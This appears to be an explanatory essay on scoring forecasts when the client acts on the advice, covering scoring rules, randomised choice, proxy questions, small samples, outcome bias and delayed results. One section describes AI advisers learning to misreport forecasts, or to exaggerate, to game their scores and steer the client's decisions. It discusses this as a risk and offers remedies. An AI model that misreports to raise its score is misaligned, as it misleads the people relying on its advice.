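The company sometimes has to take an option it believes is worse, which in the example lowers its chance of success from 60% to 57.25%. The company considering a foreign market expected to gain €8 million by entering alone and €4.65 million by entering with a partner. Taking the partner one time in twenty would cost it about €170,000 on average. That may be a fair price for honest advice, but a low average cost doesn't help a company that decides only once and draws an option that ruins it.

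Dividing by a small chance also makes the scores very noisy. If an option has a 5% chance of being drawn, the company multiplies its score by 20. The adviser that lies about A has a penalty below 0.003 in about 92% of decisions, while the honest adviser's penalty is never below 0.05. The liar gets a large penalty, 19.6, only when the company draws A and A succeeds. This happens 3% of the time, so there is a 54% chance that it won't happen in 20 decisions. The honest adviser's penalty is lower on average, but the company may need hundreds of decisions to see the difference.

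Making the random choices rarer doesn't avoid this trade-off. At 1%, the company makes fewer inferior choices but multiplies the scores by 100.

The board also has to keep its promise to act on the draw. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to take an inferior option may not be credible. If directors draw lots and get the option everyone advised against, they may well find a reason to draw again. An adviser that expects a redraw again expects to be scored only on the option it rates highest.

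### Wanting a good score and being trained on one

A human consultant might misreport to earn her fee. An AI system that pursued a good score could do the same, and if it knew how the company would use its forecasts, it could work out by reasoning alone which false report would raise its score. Even a model that doesn't pursue a good score may learn to misreport if it is trained on scores and a false report happens to earn a better one.

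*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) found that simulated advisers trained only on scores sometimes learned to misreport. The advisers were simple programs with a few adjustable numbers. Each round used two urns, and each urn was either a red type or a blue type. Two-thirds of the balls in a red-type urn were red, compared with one-third in a blue-type urn. An adviser drew a ball from one urn and gave a probability that each urn was the red type. The decision-maker, who wanted a red-type urn, opened one urn and scored the adviser only on that one.

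When the decision-maker always opened the higher-rated urn, some advisers who drew a red ball from the first urn learned to lower their forecast for the second, even though the ball carried no information about it. This made the decision-maker more likely to open the first urn, which the advisers knew something about. Most advisers still learned to report accurately, although misreporting would have earned them more. When the decision-maker instead opened the lower-rated urn 10% of the time, advisers quickly learned to report accurately, but the decision-maker made some worse choices.

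Misreporting was hard to learn because training proceeds in small steps, and a slightly false forecast usually just worsens the score. In the example with A at 60% and B at 5%, gradually lowering the forecast for A raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to about 0.54 before the company switches to B, so training would probably reverse the change long before the switch. But if A has a 30% chance and B has 25%, the penalty rises only from 0.21 to 0.2125 before the switch, then drops to about 0.19, and training could easily get past such a small rise. A trained model is therefore most likely to learn to misreport when the options' chances are close, while a model that reasons about its score could discover the strategy in either case.

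Misreporting can also affect who gets the credit without much harming the decision. In another of Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, three advisers reported in turn and the decision-maker always opened the higher-rated urn. The first adviser learned to exaggerate every forecast and took most of the reward. The others corrected for this, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as when the decision-maker chose an urn at random. A client that used these scores to choose which adviser to keep would favour the one that exaggerated.

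None of this arises when a model trains on decisions that other people have already made, because its answers can't change which option they took. The retraining experiments on public events were safe for the same reason. But the outcomes of the rejected options are still unknown, so the model gets no direct correction on those. The distortion can also return if a company tries out several models and keeps the one with the best score. Even if no model was trained on the scores, the company may pick one that happens to steer it towards predictable failures.

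### Paying for good results

A company needs to randomize its choice only if it wants an honest forecast for every option. If an honest recommendation is enough, it can pay a single adviser a percentage of the profit and follow the advice every time. Chen and colleagues show that this works because the adviser then earns most by recommending the option with the highest expected profit.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study payments for an adviser who recommends an option and also forecasts what will happen if the client follows the recommendation. When the outcome is simply success or failure, one formula that rewards honesty about both, and that follows from Chen and colleagues' general method, is

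y − (p − y)².

The adviser gets one point if the option succeeds and loses the Brier penalty whether or not it does, so higher scores are better. If q is the option's chance of success and p is the chance the adviser states, the expected score is q² − (p − q)². The adviser therefore does best by recommending the option most likely to succeed and stating its chance honestly. In the earlier example, recommending A has an expected score of 0.36, against 0.0025 for B, so the adviser no longer has a reason to lie. A company that already keeps Brier scores on its adviser's recommendations could make this change at no cost.

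The formula works only if success means the same thing for every option. If entering counts as a success when the new unit breaks even, but waiting counts as a success when one distributor stays free, an adviser will lean towards waiting because its test is easier to pass. Judging every option by the same measure, such as whether the whole company's profit exceeds a set figure in 2030, avoids this. Like profit, the score depends on the client's strength, so it can't fairly compare advisers who serve different companies.

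Paying the adviser a share of profits also fails to account for the risk of ruin. One per cent of the expected gain is €80,000 if the company enters the foreign market alone and €46,500 if it enters with a partner. An adviser paid this way would recommend entering alone, even if the possible €20 million loss would ruin the company. The company would have to base the payment on how much each result matters to it, counting a ruinous loss as far worse than its size in euros.

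A contract under which the adviser shares in gains but not losses is worse still. If entering alone had only a 30% chance of success, the company's expected gain would fall to €1 million, compared with €4.65 million from entering with a partner. But the adviser would expect to earn €150,000 for recommending entry alone and only €82,500 for recommending the partner.

Choosing the size of the share is also hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* considers a client who never learns what information was available to its experts or what it cost them to get it. If the share is too small, the experts won't do the research, and if it is too large, the client overpays. Dividing the credit among several advisers who jointly recommend an option is even harder, and Chen and colleagues leave that problem open.

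Some advisers already have a stake in the decision. A consultancy may recommend entering a market because it hopes to run the project. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes cancelling out such a stake. In his example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor pays the forecaster by an ordinary proper scoring rule, minus whatever the forecaster gains from her choice of venue. If she knows only a range for that gain, the forecaster may still profit from lying, but if she estimates the gain consistently, the profit can't exceed the width of the range.

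Boutilier's method addresses a conflict of interest but not the missing outcome, since the mayor learns whether it rained wherever she holds the ceremony.

### Finding evidence about the untried option

Besides honest advice, a client wants to know whether the adviser's forecasts for the rejected options were any good. A share of the profit doesn't measure that, but several kinds of indirect evidence can help.

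A company can score forecasts of something it will observe whichever option it takes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a company choosing which of two product lines to put into production. The decision-maker has a rough indication of how one of them would do, which she keeps to herself. She asks experts to forecast that indication, scores their forecasts against it, and then combines all the information to choose the better product. She doesn't need to choose at random, because her choice doesn't affect the scores. In simulations, advisers trained this way did about as well as a calculation that used everyone's information.

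A company considering a foreign market could commission a customer survey and ask advisers to forecast the result before anyone sees it. Suppose the survey is favourable two-thirds of the time when entry would succeed and one-third of the time when it would fail, as with the signals in the simulations. An adviser who thinks entry has a probability q of succeeding should then forecast a favourable survey with probability (1 + q)/3. If one adviser puts the chance of success at 60% and another at 5%, their survey forecasts should be 53% and 35%. The gap between them shrinks from 55 points to 18, so the company needs many more surveys than real outcomes to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

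The method also assumes that the survey's relationship to success is known and that its errors are independent of the advisers' errors. If the advisers have read the same misleading market report that shaped the survey, they will score well by repeating the report's mistake. A decision-maker without a survey or similar evidence of her own could pay one adviser a share of the profit and score the others against what that adviser observed, but this fails if the advisers collude.

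A pilot tries an option on a small scale, such as opening in one city before deciding on the whole country. This provides a real outcome even for an option that the board later rejects, but the outcome helps score that option only if it is a fair guide to the full version. Established sellers might ignore one shop but cut their prices when fifty open. The company may also assign its best manager to the pilot, and that manager couldn't run all fifty shops.

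A company can stagger a launch by drawing lots to choose which six of its twelve regions get a new service this year, then launching in the other six next year. If profits rise by 9% in the first six and by 4% in the others, the launch probably added about five percentage points. The company can then check the adviser's forecasts for both launching and not launching against results. But the comparison lasts only until the other regions launch, and it is misleading if customers in the waiting regions travel to use the new service. With only twelve regions, chance could also account for much of the difference.

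For an acquisition or a change of business model, the company may have to look at similar firms that chose differently. Those firms may also have differed in other ways, as happens when local partners accept only strong companies. Suppose 200 companies entered a market, half of them strong and half weak, and a local partner made no difference to their chances.

| | Entered with a partner | Of these, broke even | Entered alone | Of these, broke even |
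|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong companies | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| 100 weak companies | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |

Overall, 52% of the companies with partners broke even, compared with 28% of those without. Dividing each group's successes by its chance of making that choice, as in the correction for randomised choices, removes the false advantage of having a partner. Strong companies had an 80% chance of having a partner, so the 48 successes among those with partners count as 48/0.8 = 60. Weak companies had a 20% chance, so the 4 successes among those with partners count as 4/0.2 = 20. That makes 80 successes out of 200, or 40%, and the same calculation for entering alone also gives 40%.

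Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. A company that runs its own lottery knows the chances, but a company working from past records has to estimate them. It can't make the correction if the records don't show which companies were strong. If no weak company ever found a partner, the records can't show how a partner would affect one. Even good comparison cases give only a success rate for similar companies, which is a rough check on a forecast about one company.

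Finally, the client can score the forecasts behind the advice. In the market-entry example, the adviser recommended waiting partly because it expected national sales to stay below 400,000 units. That forecast can be checked whatever the company does, and the company's entry would hardly change national sales, so an ordinary Brier score gives the adviser no reason to lie about it. The forecasts of price cuts and of the new unit's profit can be checked only if the company enters.

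Accurate forecasts don't show that the recommendation based on them is right. An adviser could correctly predict low demand and still be wrong that low demand makes entering the market unprofitable. It could also score well by answering easy questions that hardly matter to the decision, so someone else should choose the questions before the adviser answers them.

### Matching the method to the decision

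Random choice suits small decisions that a company makes often and can easily reverse, such as which discount to offer or which advertisement to show. A retailer that runs 1,000 promotions a year and picks the lower-rated option 5% of the time gets 50 tests of options it would otherwise have rejected, and no single mistake costs much. The tests also make it harder for an adviser to settle on familiar options. Staggered launches suit somewhat larger decisions, if the company can divide them by region or customer.

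For a single irreversible decision, such as buying a rival, the board should take the option it thinks best and score the recommendation with a formula that rewards success as well as accuracy. It can learn more about the adviser by scoring the supporting forecasts and looking at comparable firms. A proxy is worth adding if the board can find one the adviser hasn't seen. These methods have different weaknesses, so an adviser that does well on all of them deserves more trust than one that does well on only one. Even then, the board won't know how the rejected option would have turned out.

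Drawing lots can make sense even for a large decision if the board can't tell which of its two best options is better. The board then gives up nothing in expectation, and with equal chances the scores only double. A single company learns very little from one such draw. An investment firm that owns thirty companies could draw lots for every such decision and compare the results, which would give it evidence about both options that didn't depend on which companies had chosen them.

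## How much can a handful of noisy outcomes teach?

A company can learn little about an adviser from ten results, and not much more from thirty if one recession affects them all. Telling a good adviser from a slightly worse one usually takes hundreds of forecasts, while a company may make only a few large strategic choices a year. It can learn more from each choice by recording forecasts of the steps along the way. Thousands of companies consulting the same model could produce enough outcomes to judge it, but only if they share them.

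### What one failure is worth

Suppose an adviser is either skilled, in which case 70% of its choices succeed, or unskilled, in which case 50% do. The board considers the two equally likely, and then the adviser's first choice fails. The probability that the adviser is skilled is now

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 37.5%.

The failure should make the board more doubtful, but it leaves better than one chance in three that the adviser is skilled.

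Longer records are easier to handle as odds. Each success multiplies the odds of skill by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Seven successes and three failures multiply them by 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3, which raises the probability of skill from 50% to about 70%. A skilled adviser averages seven successes in ten, but a board that concludes from this record that the adviser is skilled still has about a 30% chance of being wrong. If 70% of choices keep succeeding, the probability of skill reaches 95% after about 36 choices, which would take nine years at a company that makes four large choices a year.

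### How many forecasts it takes to separate two advisers

Suppose one adviser always states the true probability p and another is always off by d. The difference between their Brier scores on one question is

(p + d − y)² − (p − y)² = d² + 2d(p − y).

The outcome y equals p on average, so the last term averages zero and the better adviser's average lead is d². On a single question, luck can outweigh that lead, because the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). If the true probability is 50% and the worse adviser is off by 10 percentage points, the average lead is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1.

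Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level, the lead has to be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average. That gives

n ≈ 7.85 × 4p(1 − p) / d².

| Worse adviser's error | Questions, true probability 50% | Years at four questions a year | Questions, true probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
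| 5 points | 3,140 | 785 | 1,130 |
| 10 points | 785 | 196 | 283 |
| 20 points | 196 | 49 | 71 |

An adviser who gives a 70% chance to events that happen half the time is making a serious error, but a company that scored only its four large choices a year would need half a century to detect it reliably. Smaller errors are much harder to detect, because halving the size of the error quadruples the number of scored choices needed.

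Tests on public events can use far more outcomes. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) uses 334 questions, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 from more than 600,000 resolved betting markets. By the formula above, 334 questions are enough to reliably detect an error of about 15 points on questions near 50%, and 3,000 are enough to detect an error of about 5. The 2026 paper also compares two models only on questions that both answered, so neither benefits from an easier set.

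Many tests are too small for what they are meant to measure. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, acknowledges that its 50-round evaluation has only marginal statistical power. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that language models' biases had spread to human forecasters. With 179 questions, it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed. It estimates that about 500 questions would raise that chance to 80%, but its other figures imply about 1,300. In the Kickstarter tournament, 30 ventures were too few to settle whether the best model really beat the best investor (p = 0.063).

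### When outcomes share a cause

These calculations assume that each outcome is independent of the others. If any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average success rate, n outcomes carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty investments with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth about 4.4. Adding more barely helps, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case. An investment firm might own thirty companies that all need cheap credit, and a rise in interest rates would then tell it little about the thirty separate decisions to buy them.

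Comparing two advisers on the same investments partly solves this problem. If one is more optimistic about half of the companies and less optimistic about the rest, a rise in interest rates hurts its score on some and helps on others. But if it is more optimistic about all thirty, interest rates may determine which adviser looks better.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how keeping only the best-scoring forecaster rewards boldness. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased coins for a long series of flips. One lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. If all forecasts are due before the series starts, a forecaster who doesn't know which coin was chosen should give heads a 50% chance on every flip, which earns an average logarithmic penalty of 0.69. A forecaster who always says 67% gets 0.64 if the coin favours heads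 and 0.87 if it favours tails, for a worse average of 0.75. Yet if one forecaster always says 67% and another always says 33%, one of them will almost certainly beat the 50% forecaster over a long series, and a client who keeps only the best scorer will choose that one.

### Judging a decision by its result

People often draw stronger conclusions from a single result than it supports. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation could relieve it and would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew everything the physician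 had known. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and compared separate groups. The gap was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It also appeared among participants who said outcomes shouldn't count, so telling directors about the bias probably won't remove it.

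Baron and Hershey accept that a result can sometimes be fair evidence. If the board doesn't know what the adviser knew, a bad outcome may suggest that the adviser overlooked something. An outcome can also help the board improve an uncertain probability estimate for the next similar decision. In the example of the skilled and unskilled advisers, the board learned from the failure because it didn't know how often the adviser succeeded. The students already knew the odds of the operation, so one death gave them no reason to think less of the decision. A board that records the adviser's information and reasoning in advance has less to infer from the result.

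The outcome of a rejected option can also distort judgement. In experiments with monetary gambles, Baron and Hershey found that people thought better of a choice when the rejected option had turned out badly. A board that was advised to wait before entering a market may likewise think better of its adviser when a competitor enters and fails, even if the competitor was unlucky.

### When a great success is a warning

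Bold forecasters make more spectacular correct predictions than careful ones, partly because they make more spectacular predictions overall. Suppose five of a hundred new products become big hits. A careful forecaster predicts two hits and gets one right, while a bold one predicts forty and gets three right. Anyone who counts only the correct predictions will prefer the bold forecaster, even though 37 of that forecaster's 40 predictions were wrong.

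Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found this pattern in a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a Wall Street Journal survey of economists. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average, according to Keohane (2011) in *That guy who called the big one?*. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with the most correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst record. Sung Won Sohn, a bank chief executive, ranked first for 2005 after a visit to a maker of $250 jeans persuaded him to raise his growth and inflation forecasts. He had ranked 43rd and 49th of 55 in the two previous periods, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

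NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* argues that forecasters who overreact to what they see make extreme predictions more often, so more of their extreme predictions come true by luck. The survey data cover only three years and about 50 economists. A correct bold forecast can still come from real insight, and to distinguish that from luck, the client needs the adviser's misses as well as its hits.

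Companies' results mislead in the same way. Suppose a steady strategy always earns 5%, while a risky one has a 10% chance of earning 50% and otherwise loses 10%, for an average loss of 4%. If twenty companies independently try the risky strategy, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them earns 50% and beats every steady company. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model by the organisation scholar James March in which coming first depends more on the variability of a company's results as the number of competitors grows, until nothing else matters. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, apply the same caution to judgements of ability. A board that copies the most successful company in its industry may therefore adopt a strategy that loses money on average.

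### False lessons from experience

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about what caused the result. In a boom, almost any way of entering a market works, so a company becomes attached to the one it happened to use. In a slump, nothing works, so the company keeps changing its approach. Targets can create the same illusion. If the board resets the profit target every year to match recent results, whether the company beats it is nearly a matter of chance.

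Outcomes also depend on practice. A company that has entered five markets through partners gets better at managing partners. Its sixth partnership may then do better than its first attempt to enter alone, even if entering alone would work better for a company equally experienced at both. Levitt and March call this a competency trap.

People also explain results in ways that suit them. Levitt and March describe leaders who credit successes to themselves and blame failures on others, and new leaders who judge earlier results more harshly than their predecessors did. When a policy fails, its supporters tend to conclude that the organisation didn't pursue it vigorously enough. A model that learns from a company's reviews of its failures may treat these excuses as facts.

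*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) reviews how organizations can learn from rare events by examining each one in more detail and by simulating events that didn't happen. After a failed market entry, a company could interview customers, distributors and former employees. It could also work out what would have happened if an important distributor had signed with a competitor. Both methods can suggest causes that can't be seen in the profit figure. But fifty interviews about one failure all concern the same recession and the same country manager, and Levitt and March caution that hypothetical histories introduce new errors.

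### Tracing a failure to its source

A bad result can come from a wrong forecast, a wrong weighing of the options, poor execution or bad luck. The final profit figure doesn't show which, but forecasts recorded at the start can help.

Suppose the company enters the foreign market alone in 2027. The adviser has put the chance of break-even by June 2030 at 40%, and has broken that figure down. It gives a 90% chance that rivals will cut their prices and a 70% chance that the company will open its shops on time. If rivals cut prices, the chance of break-even is 44% with the shops open on time and 14% with them late. If rivals don't cut prices, it is 85%. These figures combine to give the original forecast:

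0.9 × (0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.14) + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.40.

The rivals then cut their prices, the shops open late and the unit fails to break even.

| Date | What the company has learned | Chance of break-even on the recorded forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Nothing yet | 40% |
| June 2028 | Rivals have cut prices | 35% |
| December 2028 | The shops opened late | 14% |
| June 2030 | The unit has not broken even | 0% |

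The price cuts, which managers might blame, lowered the chance of success by only 5 points because the adviser had expected them. The late opening lowered it by 21 points, so poor execution is the most likely cause of the failure. If the shops had opened on time, the chance would have risen to 44%, and bad luck would have been enough to explain a failure.

If the adviser had instead given price cuts only a 20% chance, the original forecast of break-even would have been 75%, and the cuts would have lowered it by 40 points. The forecast of rivals' behaviour would then be the most likely source of the error. But events given a 20% chance should still happen one time in five, so the board should check how often the adviser has misjudged rivals before revising anything.

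The board doesn't need to wait for results to check whether the adviser weighed the options badly. If the adviser recommended entering alone even though a €20 million loss would ruin the company, the recommendation was wrong in January 2027, whatever happened later. Writing down the possible gains and losses, and how much the company can afford to lose, makes this mistake visible.

This method relies on the adviser's conditional forecasts being roughly right. If the adviser keeps giving a 30% chance of delay but the shops open late in six launches out of ten, the adviser is overrating the company's ability to execute, and part of what looked like poor execution is a forecasting error. Someone other than the adviser and the project's managers should record when the shops open, because the date affects how both are judged.

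### Getting more from few outcomes

Breaking decisions into smaller forecasts also gives the company more to score. Ten forecasts for each of twenty decisions make 200, but forecasts about the same decision share causes. If their correlation is 0.2, each set of ten is worth about 3.6 independent forecasts, for a total of about 71. That is much better than 20, but still well short of the 196 needed to find a 20-point error on questions near 50%. A company learns more from forecasts of outcomes with different causes, such as a rival's prices, a regulator's approval and a new manager's arrival, than from forecasts of sales in three neighbouring cities.

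Easy questions can flatter an adviser, so the company should compare its score with a base rate, the usual frequency of success in similar cases. One common measure is

skill = 1 − (adviser's Brier score / base rate's Brier score).

If 80% of comparable market entries succeed, always forecasting 80% gives a Brier score of 0.16. An adviser with the same score has a skill score of zero, even though 0.16 looks good next to the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Comparing results with other entries in the same year also removes some of the effect of a boom or recession, but the companies compared have to be similar. Levitt and March point out that when every company in an industry measures itself against the average, some will stay above it for years and others below it. A strong company could therefore credit its adviser for an advantage it already had.

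Pooling results across companies supplies more cases, but they are less representative of any one company. Suppose a company wants to know how often its market entries will succeed, and the true rate is 50%. An estimate from five of its own past entries has a typical error of 22 percentage points. An estimate from 500 other companies has a typical error of about 2 points, plus any gap between those companies' success rate and this one's. The pooled estimate is the better guide unless that gap exceeds about 22 points. If the company has fifty past entries of its own, that threshold falls to about 7 points. The calculations require independent outcomes, so a shared recession would make both estimates less reliable.

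Companies may be slow to use such a pool. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* cites research finding that railroads concentrated on their own train accidents when performance was close to target and turned to other railroads' accidents after poor results. Levitt and March add that companies overestimate how much experience a pool contains when its cases aren't independent, and that part of what a company learns from others may derive from its own earlier ideas.

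With few outcomes, the company should also revise slowly. If the board in the first example dismisses its adviser after one failure, a skilled adviser has a 66% chance of being dismissed within three decisions. If the board waits until the probability that the adviser is skilled falls below 20%, a skilled adviser has at most a 25% chance of ever being dismissed. However, an unskilled adviser then stays for more than fifteen decisions on average, or about four years at four decisions a year. Levitt and March warn that frequent small changes alter a situation before anyone has understood it, and so tend to produce random drift. The same caution applies to retraining a model on one company's few past decisions.

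### A model that thousands of companies consult

If 5,000 companies ask the same model about entering foreign markets, the model's developer could in principle collect enough outcomes in one round to detect a 5-point error. The developer might find that the model consistently underestimates price cuts. No client could have established this alone, and the error would have misled all of them in the meantime.

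Shared causes reduce this advantage sharply. Suppose only 500 of the companies report their results, all from the same industry and year, and the correlation between outcomes is just 0.02. Those results would give about as much information about the success rate as 46 independent ones. If the 500 companies were spread evenly over ten unrelated industries, with the same correlation within each, their results would be equivalent to about 250 independent ones. The developer should therefore care as much about the variety of its clients as about their number. The model itself can create a shared cause if its advice leads many companies into the same market at once.

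Confidentiality is an obstacle to sharing outcomes that is harder to overcome. Levitt and March observe that companies lose competitive position when they share technical secrets, and a record of failed strategies could likewise help a rival. Csaszar and colleagues expect good AI forecasts to become widely available, which would shift the advantage to companies with private data and the ability to act on it. If they are right, companies will have even more reason to keep their outcomes private.

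Voluntary reporting would also distort the record. If half of all market entries succeed and successful companies are twice as likely to report, 67% of the reported entries will be successes. A model that correctly forecasts 50% would look too pessimistic, and retraining it on those reports would make its forecasts worse. The developer could reduce this bias by having clients agree, before they know the result, to report it.

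Companies could share less than their full plans. To check calibration, the developer needs only the type of question, the probability and the outcome. With these records, the developer could discover, for example, that events the model rates at 70% happen half the time. But these records wouldn't show whether a local partner helps weak companies more than strong ones. That requires details about the company and the partner, which are the most likely to identify the client.

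Even complete records from one company might not apply to another. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* cites the strategy scholar Daniel Levinthal's warning that the results of randomised trials also depend on where researchers ran them. This matters less for events that recur in much the same form, such as late openings and price cuts, than for the novel strategies Teppo Felin has in mind.

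## What can be done when outcomes take years to arrive?

A company that waits three years for each result learns slowly, and by then it has usually replaced the model that gave the advice. It can score the advice sooner by using a substitute for the final result, such as an early sales figure, the model's own next forecast or the opinion of other forecasters. A substitute helps only if it is closely related to the real outcome, which is hard to check without waiting. People have sometimes forecast well ten or more years ahead, but the best evidence for this concerns slow political changes.

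### What the delay costs

Online learning theory studies learners that make a series of decisions and get feedback as they go. It measures performance by regret, which is how much worse a learner has done in total than if it had followed the best single rule from the start. For a company, such a rule might be "always follow adviser A". Many learning methods guarantee that regret after n decisions stays below c√n, where c is a constant, so the average regret per decision shrinks as n grows.

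Now suppose the company makes k more decisions before it learns the result of the first. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, build on a solution that Weinberger and Ordentlich analysed in 2002. The learner runs k + 1 separate copies of its method and consults them in rotation, so each copy knows the result of its last decision before it makes another. But each copy learns from only n/(k + 1) decisions, and the guarantee for all of them together becomes

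(k + 1) × c√(n/(k + 1)) = √(k + 1) × c√n.

A company that makes one strategic decision a quarter and judges each after three years has k = 12, so its guarantee is √13, or about 3.6, times worse than with immediate feedback. To guarantee the same average regret, it needs 13 times as many decisions, for example 260 over 65 years instead of 20 over five years.

The factor depends on the learning method. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) suggests the same rotation for a method whose regret grows as n^(2/3), which makes the factor the cube root of the number of copies, or roughly 2.3 for this company.

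These figures describe the worst case, in which the world changes in whatever way hurts the learner most. For example, conditions might stay the same for thirteen quarters and then change completely, so the company learns what worked only after it has stopped working. If conditions never change and results vary only by chance, Joulani and colleagues show that delay adds to regret but doesn't multiply it. The company makes about a dozen decisions without feedback at the start, then learns at the normal pace. Real markets probably fall between these two cases.

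Delay also matters less when the missing results would barely have changed the forecast. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) splits a delayed forecaster's regret into the regret it would have had without the delay and the extra loss from using out-of-date forecasts. If twelve more results would have moved an adviser's estimate only from 40% to 42%, the company lost almost nothing by not having them.

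All of this assumes that results arrive by a known date. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that if delays have no upper limit, even an optimal forecaster's average regret may never approach zero, which is another reason to give every question a fixed date.

### Scoring a model nobody uses any more

AI models go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the research group's index of AI capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, the lead would change more than twenty times during a three-year forecast. Few companies switch models that often, but even one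 that switches once a year will be on its fourth model when the result arrives.

The company can still learn from the score how good its questions were. By 2030 it will know which questions it could resolve and which mattered to whether the entry succeeded, and it can use those lessons with whichever model it consults next.

The company can also learn about its way of consulting models, but only if it planned for this in 2027. For example, it could have asked the old model every question twice, once with the success rates of similar companies and once without. It could then compare both sets of answers with the results to see whether the success rates helped. A newer model might look up these rates without being told to, so providing them may no longer help by the time the results are known.

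The score is least informative about the new model, though models from one developer may share errors because they share training data and methods. Suppose the old model gave price cuts a 20% chance in cases where they happened 60% of the time. The company can test its current model on similar cases from new markets. If that model also estimates about 20%, the company has reason to suspect the same error without waiting another three years.

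Giving the new model the old record may not be enough. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models improve by repeatedly playing a complicated board game. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that they learn from experience. A company can at least ask each new model every question that is still open. It can then use one result to score several models, although the later ones will have predicted less far ahead.

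### Forecasts ten and twenty-five years ahead

Old forecasts provide limited evidence about whether anyone can predict events years ahead. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* found that past long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge and rarely came with numerical probabilities. Open Philanthropy adds that a government agency may stop reliably measuring the forecast quantity before the forecast comes due.

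Philip Tetlock's older data avoid most of these problems. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last outcomes were known in 2022.

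The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better). The "frequency" columns show the score from giving every case the same probability, equal to how often the event happened. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so this score is difficult to beat.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: frequency | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: frequency |
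|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly better than other forecasters. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, and accuracy on borders fell 2.5 times as fast as accuracy on proliferation as forecasts looked further ahead. Averaging several people's forecasts helped in both subjects, especially in 25-year forecasts.

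The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. They chose events that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year, so the specialists' lead rests on very few independent events. A new unit's profit also changes much faster than a border, so these results provide little evidence about forecasts of break-even.

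The study does suggest a check on long-range forecasts that needs no outcome at all. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening within T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

If the chance that a large rival enters the market is 10% each year, the chance over three years is 27%. Tetlock's forecasters tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods, though the nuclear specialists did better. A company can ask its adviser about one year and three years separately and compare the answers. A large mismatch deserves an explanation, though the yearly risk may change, and consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

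Short-range scores might also show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, that nothing changes and that current trends continue. The median forecast was much better than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

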